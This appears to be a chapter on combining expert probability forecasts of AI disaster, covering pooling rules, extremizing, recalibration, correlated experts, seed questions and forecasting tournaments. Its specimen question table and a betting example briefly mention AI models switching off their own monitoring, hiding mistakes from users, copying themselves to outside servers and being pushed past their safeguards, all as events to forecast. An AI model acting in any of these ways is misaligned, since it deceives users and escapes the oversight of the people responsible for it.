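Once everyone has given their reasons, the official still needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines their different probabilities into one. Suppose five AI safety researchers put the chance of an AI disaster before 2035 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and no seed questions are good enough to weight the researchers. Two common rules give 13.2% and 3.5% for this panel, and a third gives about 0.1%.

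### Five answers, four results

The mean adds the five probabilities and divides by five. The median takes the middle one. The geometric mean of odds works with odds, p/(1 − p), which are 1 to 999 for the lowest answer here and 1 to 1 for the highest:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃ × odds₄ × odds₅)^(1/5)

This gives odds of 0.036, or a probability of 3.5%. Forecasters also call this method averaging log odds, because it is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. Extremizing then raises the pooled odds to a power above 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. The table uses a power of 2 and shows how each rule's result changes when the panel changes.

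| Rule | All five | Without the 50% answer | If the lowest answer were one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| Median | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Same, extremized | 0.13% | 0.02% | 0.008% |

One researcher's estimate accounts for 10 of the 13.2 percentage points in the mean. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to very low answers. If one researcher's answer changes from one in a thousand to one in a million, the pooled figure falls by about three quarters. The median doesn't reflect how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, even when there are good reasons for them.

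### What each rule assumes

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives the correct probability. The mean is correct if the experts' numbers describe alternatives, exactly one of which is true. For the panel, that would mean one researcher has the right picture of AI and the official has no idea which one. An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the mean on this ground and also points out that decisions depend on probabilities, not log odds. If a licensing law would save lives only in a disaster, doubling the probability of disaster doubles the law's expected benefit. The chance that the 50% researcher is right therefore matters far more than whether the lowest answer should be 0.1% or 0.0001%.

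The mean's Brier score is also never worse than the average of the individual scores. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes an AI system that forecasts each question five times, includes a short proof of this. If the disaster happens, the mean of the five answers scores 0.75 and the researchers average 0.79. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.02 and 0.05. The geometric mean of odds would score 0.93 in the first case, which is worse than the researchers' average. The system's designers still prefer to average log odds on one set of questions, for what they say are empirical reasons.

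Readers of the essay objected that forecasting data favour the other rules. One cited Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the median and the average of log odds consistently beat the mean on single yes-or-no questions. Another imagined nine people who give a lottery ticket a one in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth person who says one in ten. The mean gives the ticket about a 1% chance. A third reader replied that the tenth person is sometimes the only one who has looked up the answer, and it's impossible to tell which case applies from the numbers alone.

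Consistency is another reason to consider the mean. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. An analyst can rescale the results, but then the answer for one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the others. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) reviews a theorem that explains the problem. If a rule sets the pooled probability of every event using only the experts' probabilities for that event, and treats all events alike, it must be a mean, possibly a weighted one.

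The mean is inconsistent in another way, because it depends on whether the official pools the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose all five researchers agree that a new test result is four times as likely if a disaster is coming as if it isn't. If each researcher updates and the official then takes the mean, the pooled estimate is 26%. If the official takes the mean first, which is 13.2%, and then updates it, the estimate is 38%. In either order, the geometric mean of odds gives 12.5% and the median gives 17.4%.

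Tammet and colleagues also simulated a bettor who combines two sources with the wrong rule, then divides a stake between "yes" and "no" according to the pooled probability. The table converts their results into the share of wealth the bettor would typically lose after ten bets, compared with someone who knew the correct probability. Multiplying the odds without taking a root is correct when the sources have independent evidence and started from 50%.

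| Where the two numbers come from | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alternatives, one of them true | 0% | 1% | 45% |
| Independent evidence | 46% | 38% | 0% |
| Independent evidence, with both sources doubling their log odds through overconfidence | 10% | 0% | 56% |

The geometric mean of odds looks like a sensible compromise here, but the simulations didn't include the panel's main difficulty, an answer 500 times as high as another. When answers are that far apart, an official should publish all five along with the mean and the median. The choice of rule may not affect the decision. An official who would act on any risk above 2% would act whether they used the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. With a threshold of 4%, an official using the geometric mean of odds would wait.

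### Averaging ranges

When experts estimate a quantity such as a date, an analyst can average either their percentiles or their whole distributions. Suppose two researchers estimate how long it will take for a freely downloadable model to match today's best commercial one. One gives a 90% range of 2 to 6 months, and the other gives 14 to 20 months. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 8 to 13 months, but each researcher thinks there is less than a 5% chance that it will happen in that period. Averaging the distributions, which means taking the mean of the researchers' probabilities for every possible date, gives a range of roughly 2 to 20 months.

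Averaging the experts' percentiles is easy to explain and keeps the combined range about as narrow as their individual ranges. This is reasonable if the experts share a view of the problem and differ only through small errors of judgment. If they have different theories, averaging hides the disagreement and produces a date none of them believes in.

The evidence favours combining experts' distributions over averaging their medians. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, reports that across 49 panels, averaging the medians produced a mean error of 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for the median of the equally weighted distributions. A few very large errors dominate averages like these, and the typical difference is much smaller, but policymakers have good reason to fear very large errors.

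### Why extremizing is risky here

The case for extremizing starts from the fact that averaging doesn't add evidence together. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each gives a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip. Two thirds is also the right pooled answer if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the right answer is three quarters. Any average of the two reports is two thirds in both cases.

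How far to extremize therefore depends on how much evidence the experts share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing and those from very different sources need a lot. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) adds that teams of superforecasters often need almost none, because each member's forecast already uses nearly everything the team knows. AI safety researchers read many of the same papers and test results, so their forecasts probably need relatively little extremizing.

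Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, show that when forecasters share information, it can even be right to move their average toward the base rate instead of away from it. The base rate is the probability everyone would give without any special information. They also argue that analysts should measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate, not from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one.

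Nobody knows the base rate for an AI disaster, and the result depends heavily on it. Squaring the panel's pooled odds moves the figure from 3.5% down to 0.13%, because it treats 50% as the starting point. If the researchers all started from 1%, then 3.5% means that their evidence raised the risk, and doubling the distance from the starting point on the log-odds scale gives 11%. Full independence would make the difference absurd. Extended from two experts to five, Tammet and colleagues' formula for independent evidence is

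pooled odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃ × odds₄ × odds₅ × ((1 − s)/s)⁴

where s is the probability from which everyone started. With s at 50%, the answer is about 6 in 100 million. With s at 1%, it is 85%.

In the workshop on replicating published findings, the most consistently successful rule extremized the average probability, meaning it moved it towards 0 or 1, but the researchers could check 25 outcomes to see whether that helped. An official who can't check outcomes shouldn't extremize. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) treats the multiplier on each expert's log odds as a "trust weight" and recommends lowering it when experts may be correlated.

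### What discussion adds

Some of the disagreement among the five answers may come from a misunderstanding, which a formula can't correct. Suppose the researcher who said 50% was counting a thousand deaths spread over years of accidents with self-driving cars, while the others were thinking of a single event. After learning what the others meant, the researcher lowers the answer to 15%. The mean falls from 13.2% to 6.2% and the geometric mean of odds from 3.5% to 2.5%, so the choice of rule matters less.

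In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons, and the experts answer again, sometimes for several rounds. Because nobody knows who said what, a junior researcher can disagree with a future employer, but experts can't easily question one another.

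The IDEA protocol, which the Great Barrier Reef study used, allows them to talk:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and answers it privately.
2. Discuss: the experts see everyone's answers and compare their evidence and their readings of the question, with a facilitator's help.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second answer.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second answers with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree.

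The reef groups' ranges contained the truth more often after discussion, but the study had no Delphi group, so it can't show whether open discussion is better than exchanging anonymous summaries. The groups also estimated quantities that people could soon measure, and discussion may help less when people can't settle an argument by checking the facts.

Experts who discuss a question hear the same arguments, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. The analyst should therefore keep the answers from before and after discussion, and ask everyone who changed their answer why. A researcher who learned that others were answering a different question has a good reason to change. But if five people end up near 5% and nobody can name a fact or argument that changed their mind, the first answers are probably the better guide to how uncertain the panel is. In a small field where panel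 members may review one another's grant applications, the official could keep the numbers anonymous and have the panel discuss the evidence openly.

### Correcting numbers for past bias

If everyone on a panel makes the same mistake, reweighting their answers won't correct it. When all the answers are between 40% and 50%, no weighted average of them can be 14%. Recalibration can reach 14% because it adjusts the pooled number based on how past forecasts compared with what happened.

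Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has enough past forecasts to check against outcomes. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares the group's expert forecasts of 69 harmful events, such as deadly violence over an election result, with what happened. An average of 254 experts forecast each event. They gave the events an average probability of about 45%, but only 22% happened.

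The error was much larger for high forecasts than for low ones. When individual experts gave an event less than a 10% chance, their forecasts averaged 5% and the events happened 3% of the time. When they gave more than 90%, the events happened only 61% of the time. Little fitted a curve relating the experts' median forecast to how often events occurred, then used it to correct each new forecast. A median of 70% became 41%, and 50% became 14%.

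The table shows the effect on the Brier score.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

On these figures, correcting for bias helped more than pooling hundreds of people did. The corrected scores probably overstate the method's accuracy, since Little appears to have tested the curve on the same events he used to fit it. Many of the events also belonged to the same few election cycles, so the 69 events provide less information than 69 unrelated ones would.

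Bright Line Watch now publishes corrected forecasts alongside the raw ones. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports its July 2026 survey of 568 political scientists. Their corrected forecast was a 14% chance that two or more losers of competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after that year's elections. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 17%, and forecasts from three AI systems ranged from 26% to 42%. The experts also estimated, on average, a 27% chance that such a refusal would succeed if it happened. Bright Line Watch thinks this is probably too high as well, but has no past forecasts of that kind to base a correction on.

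AI safety has the same difficulty with forecasts of disaster. Four of the five researchers put the chance at 10% or less, and biases in that range are hard to measure. If 69 events each have a 5% chance, about three or four should happen. If the true chance is 2%, one or two should, and luck could easily hide that difference.

Borrowing a correction from another field would be a mistake. The political scientists were too pessimistic, while experts on COVID-19 mostly guessed too low. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, an EconoTimes article, describes a 2026 analysis of about a million resolved forecasts, which were well calibrated overall but systematically too high or too low in some of the most consequential areas. An official could start a record for AI safety with forecasts that look a few months ahead, and use it to correct other forecasts of that kind.

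### Twenty experts who count as two

Adding experts helps because their errors partly cancel out, and it helps less if they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each expert's error has variance v, and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of the average error of n experts is then

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent experts, it would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the panel is worth:

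effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 are worth about as much as 1.9 independent experts (20/10.5). With that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/r, or 2.

| Experts on the panel | r = 0.1 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

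The middle column comes from real panels. Cooke studied 40 of them, each with at least ten experts and ten questions with known answers, and recorded where the truth fell in each expert's distribution. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. He points out that scientists on a panel have similar training, follow the same literature and often know each other.

Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for AI safety researchers, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. Many took the same introductory courses and went through the same few fellowships, where they learned the same accounts of how AI might go wrong. If those accounts leave out an important safeguard, everyone who relies on them will overestimate the risk. Researchers at the same company see the same unpublished results and may all misjudge how typical the company's models are. The field also depends on one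 large funder, which could have a similar effect if applicants choose topics and assumptions they expect the funder to find plausible. The evidence for shared training is stronger than the evidence that funding changes anyone's forecasts.

Experts' errors could be less correlated on narrow questions. For example, two researchers who learned the same theory of catastrophe may still use different methods to predict next year's test scores.

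### Who enters the field

Even a thousand AI safety researchers with independent errors could give a misleading average, because people who are worried about AI are more likely to join the field. Imagine 1,000 machine-learning researchers, of whom 200 put the risk of disaster at 20% and 800 put it at 1%. If one in ten of the worried group and one in a hundred of the others move into AI safety, the field gains 20 worried people and eight unworried ones. The average estimate is 4.8% in the original group but 14.6% among the 28 who move, and the median rises even more, from 1% to 20%.

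*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of selection. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at between 40% and 60%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Selection doesn't explain the whole gap, because the audience wasn't a sample of AI experts and the questions differed in wording and date. The pooling rule also makes a large difference. The mean of the 1,321 answers in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, more than three times the median.

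In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) compared groups of experts by surveying 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
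|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups disagree sharply about how large the risk is, but all lean towards taking it seriously. The averages are rough. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship, which also funded the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part. He ran the survey before the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026, so opinions about existing methods may have changed.

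Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. 63% of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.

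Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already dismiss the danger have little reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. As part of his survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. That counts slightly against the idea that the sceptics only lacked information, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

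An official can't treat the number of worried people in AI safety as evidence of how large the risk is, because people who are worried about AI are more likely to enter the field. This doesn't show that they are wrong, and some may have entered because they looked at the evidence early and found it convincing. The machine-learning profession has selection effects too, since people who think the technology is too dangerous to build are less likely to stay.

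### Agreement within a panel

In his 40 panels, Cooke found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed, although officials often find agreement reassuring. Where experts' median estimates tended to fall on the same side of the true value, the experts were worse calibrated on average, but the averages of their medians had smaller percentage errors.

He also found that the experts who agreed most with their colleagues about which ranges would contain the truth tended to be better calibrated than the rest on panels that were well calibrated overall, but worse on badly calibrated panels. Agreement therefore helps an official only if there is some other reason to think the panel is good, such as its answers to seed questions. If all five researchers had said 5%, their agreement alone would not have shown that the estimate was right.

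Cooke concludes that officials should look for better experts rather than more of them. In his panels, averaging everyone's medians was barely more accurate than picking one expert at random. This seems to conflict with the study of economists, where averaging 208 forecasts cut the error almost in half. The results probably differ because some of Cooke's questions allowed errors of a factor of a million, and one guess that far off can ruin an average. The economists were forecasting key presses and could not be wrong by that much. Questions about the damage from an AI disaster are more like Cooke's because they also leave room for very large errors.

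### Building a better panel

An official can reduce the effect of correlated errors more by including specialists from other fields than by making the panel larger. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.5 within AI safety and within another group of specialists, but only 0.1 between the two groups. By the same reasoning as before, three people from each group are worth about 2.6 independent experts, while twenty AI safety researchers are worth 1.9. This assumes that both groups are equally accurate, so the other specialists have to know something about the question. Computer security specialists could help estimate the chance that someone will steal a model, and machine-learning academics could judge how fast capabilities will grow.

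When choosing the AI safety researchers, the official could list where each candidate trained and works and who funds them, then limit how many seats go to people with the same background. Drawing names at random from relevant papers would avoid relying on nominations, which tend to favour people who already know each other. The draw would still only reach people who chose to enter the field, so the official also needs people who considered the arguments and weren't persuaded. They can be hard to recruit, because someone who thinks the risk is negligible may not want to spend two days discussing it, but paying people for their time should help. The official should also publish how many people from each group declined.

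Field's results suggest that many outsiders won't know the main arguments, so the panel should ask for their estimates both before and after briefing them. If academics who start at 1% move to 5% after reading the strongest cases for and against concern, lack of information probably explains part of the gap between the two groups. If they stay at 1%, the two groups disagree about something else, and the panel can try to find out what.

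*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate bets with their reputations at stake. On the panel of five, the researchers who said 0.1% and 50% could look for an event in the next year to which they give very different probabilities, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside server without permission. They would agree in advance on the bet's wording, who decides whether the event has happened, and how much each researcher should change their estimate if it does or doesn't.

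## Testing AI safety researchers on questions with known answers

A bet tests two researchers on one event, but scoring a whole panel takes about 15 seed questions. For AI safety researchers, these should be about AI or a closely related subject. Answers come quickly in this subject, so even people with four years' experience can build up a record. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster could already say by mid-August how each of ten predictions about AI's abilities at the end of the year stood.

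### Eight specimen questions

The table lists eight questions an analyst could ask a panel advising on the licensing bill. The experts would give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. "Own" means AI safety, and "adjacent" covers AI capabilities, the use of AI and computer security.

| No. | Subject | Type | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own | Prediction | In what percentage of 200 test runs next month will a named company's new model switch off its own monitoring? |
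| 2 | Own | Prediction | How many incidents will a named public database of AI incidents add next quarter? |
| 3 | Own | Retrodiction | In what percentage of runs did a named model hide a mistake from its user, in a finished but unpublished evaluation? |
| 4 | Own | Retrodiction | How many hours did hired testers need to get past a named model's safeguards, according to their private log? |
| 5 | Adjacent | Prediction | What will be the highest score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of next quarter? |
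| 6 | Adjacent | Prediction | By how many points will the best downloadable model trail the best commercial one on a named coding test in three months? |
| 7 | Adjacent | Retrodiction | What percentage of a named ministry's staff used an AI system last month, according to an unpublished survey? |
| 8 | Adjacent | Retrodiction | How many days did a named company take to fix the last serious flaw in its software, according to its internal records? |

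The official wants to know how soon a freely downloadable model will match today's best commercial one, and Question 6 is close to that. Question 2 is harder than it looks because the count depends on both how many incidents occur and how many people report them.

Laboratories would have to share the answers to questions 3 and 4 in confidence. In a small field, some panel members may have seen those results or helped to produce them, in which case a good score would show only that they had access. The analyst can ask about this beforehand and keep spare questions ready, because everyone has to answer the same set and a question known to one member would have to be replaced for all of them.

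The wording also needs care, because AI tests change and companies sometimes train models on the problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a report on a monthly survey of AI experts, includes a FrontierMath question that an analyst could copy. The answer is to come from Epoch AI, which created the test, and covers only the three original levels of difficulty. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the organisers will try to have someone run the models on the April 2025 version. They can adjust or reject a score if a model was trained on the problems, and if no credible score exists, they will consult at least three outside experts.

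Questions 5 and 6 depend on how fast AI is improving, and question 1 may too. The analyst should therefore include plenty of questions like 4, 7 and 8, whose answers have different causes.

### What forecasters got right and wrong in 2022

AI experts have already answered questions of this sort. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who were invited for their forecasting records. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

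Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
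| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. An official could multiply these ratios and conclude that the evidence favoured the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were unrelated. All four could have happened because AI improved faster than expected. In that case, together they provide little more evidence than one result would, and favour the experts by somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1.

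The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they study, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. If the seed questions were all about AI, good scores could reflect either that habit or knowledge.

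Over all 38 questions, experts answering within their own specialty were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, which would put a typical one at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation.

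Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Their combined forecasts did slightly better than assuming no change, but there was no sign that they beat the trend. An analyst should therefore include a trend line in the panel and treat its forecasts like an expert's. If the best score on a test rose from 40% to 50% last quarter, the trend line predicts 60% next quarter, and the analyst can use the errors of earlier extrapolations to set a range around that forecast. An adviser who can't beat the trend line may still be worth hearing, but hasn't shown special insight into the pace of AI.

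The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Questions like these can favour sceptics even when the sceptics are wrong. If a seed set contains 20 unrelated events, each with a true chance of 5%, there is a 36% chance that none happens. In that case, someone who said 0.1% every time will score better than someone who correctly said 5%. That bias would matter on a panel whose estimates of disaster range from 0.1% to 50%.

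### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The tournament's organisers wanted to know whether accuracy on short-run questions could show whose views about humanity's long-term future to trust. They compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

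The better short-run forecasters' typical estimate of long-run risk did not differ from everyone else's, which is modest evidence against using seed questions as a guide to distant risks. If short-run skill carried over strongly, the better forecasters should have been closer to the right answer, and their typical estimate would probably have been different. This doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare short-run accuracy only with people's long-run forecasts, not with how accurate those forecasts turn out to be.

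The evidence is only modest because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If luck causes three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and estimates of risk would show up as about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), roughly the smallest that a sample of 169 can distinguish from zero. The participants had also all done much better than the public, and the effect of skill is hard to see among people whose skill differs little.

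The result means that officials are unlikely to settle a dispute about long-run risk by using short-run scores. Weights unrelated to people's views leave a large panel's average roughly unchanged, but can change a small panel's average a lot by chance. If two of the five researchers whose estimates run from 0.1% to 50% got 58% and 42% of the weight, as Ana and Ben did, the combined chance of disaster could range from 0.5% to 33%, depending on which two they were.

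The case for weighting experts by their answers to seed questions is stronger when the forecast is near-term and similar to those questions. Someone who has accurately predicted the gap between downloadable and commercial models for several quarters deserves extra weight on when it will close. Their estimate of the chance of disaster by 2035 should count the same as everyone else's until there is evidence that their skill extends that far. Even for long-range forecasts, seed questions can identify people who habitually give ranges that are much too narrow.

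Better evidence should arrive in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions reaches its deadline. For one question, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight. Even if they clearly are, their accuracy on questions about the decades from 2030 to 2100 would remain untested.

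### A standing panel of AI experts

In June 2025 the same institute began a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, answer surveys about the progress and effects of AI. At the start, about 40% of the experts were in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons.

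Murphy and colleagues deliberately recruited prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 41 of the 76 computer scientists are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. Once enough answers are known, researchers could therefore use LEAP to test whether eminence helps people forecast AI. So far, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists have made similar predictions, and superforecasters have expected only slightly less progress than the experts.

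LEAP also shows how much uncertainty an official misses by consulting one person. On questions where experts gave ranges, 49% of the total variation came from the uncertainty within each expert's own answer and the rest from disagreement between experts. Because width grows with the square root of variation, a typical expert's range would be only about 70% as wide as one that covered the whole panel's uncertainty.

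The panel's main results are forecasts that have not yet been scored for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* leaves identifying the most accurate panelists to future work. The panel is collecting forecasts that could be used for this. The eighth survey, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about near-term results on a test from the evaluation group METR that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. It also repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040, so researchers can begin to see which panelists change their minds.

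### A mathematical proof and a disputed deadline

One LEAP forecast was tested within 14 months. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The table shows the experts' answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). A quarter of the experts gave the lower figure or less, and a quarter gave the upper figure or more.

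| By the end of | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

In November 2026, AI helped to solve two of them. The first was the Yang-Mills problem, from particle physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks of the proof's 175,187 files found no errors.

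LEAP will record a "yes" for 2027 only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. Without that report, the answer is "no" even if a proof is correct, which an official might not expect. The AI's help counts as substantial only if a majority of five specialist mathematicians judge that it was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

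The AI's contribution is unlikely to be the obstacle. Alpöge (2026) wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Clay Institute's position is less certain. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute won't award the prize for a computer check alone, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. That may take some time. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide for human readers, but its 22 November version still relied on the computer-checked files for essential steps.

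Clay's rules also require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, so this proof can't win the prize before late 2028. LEAP requires only a report, not an award, so Clay could still confirm the solution in time for the 2027 deadline. If Clay waits until the award to confirm it, the forecast for 2027 will count as "no" even though the proof existed a year before the deadline.

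This would reverse the ranking of some experts. For example, one expert might give a 10% chance for 2027 and another 45%, which would be roughly in the highest tenth of the panel's forecasts. If the answer is "yes", their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.30, and the second expert looks much better because lower scores are better. If it is "no", the scores are 0.01 and 0.20, and the first expert looks better. Many experts with low forecasts had mentioned the two-year rule, so they may have been judging prize procedures more than AI. An analyst who wants to measure judgment about AI should ask whether a named proof-checking program will accept a complete proof by a given date.

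One outcome is weak evidence against a 10% forecast. But this panel and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament both gave low probabilities to mathematical results that AI soon achieved, so an official should be wary when similar experts call a capability remote.

In their written reasons, experts with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore or dismiss such statements. One instead quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. DeepMind had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, and its target was a different problem, but its view of the pace of progress was closer to the truth. Policymakers have reason to check claims made by people with conflicts of interest, but not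 to assume those claims are false.

### AI systems as forecasters

An official could also ask an AI system for the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics, and its "market" questions come from prediction websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before.

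The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Critics think the market questions are too easy to answer by copying the market price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar complaint and adds that a question such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup is unlike the novel problems decision-makers want advice on. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the dispute, but an official can easily test the objection about copying by withholding market prices.

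Metaculus, the forecasting website, runs a contest called FutureEval between AI bots and ten of its professional forecasters. The questions resolve within months, and a score of zero means the two sides did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed by 20 points per question. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the gap at 0.26 points, which is far too small to be statistically significant.

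The best people still beat the best bots. Professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking that summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. The choice of bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

These results are good enough to make an AI forecaster a useful benchmark. An analyst can ask it to make the same predictions as the panel at little cost and see which experts improve on its forecasts. It should not be compared with the panel on retrodictions unless the answers are private, since they may be in its training data or it may be able to find them online.

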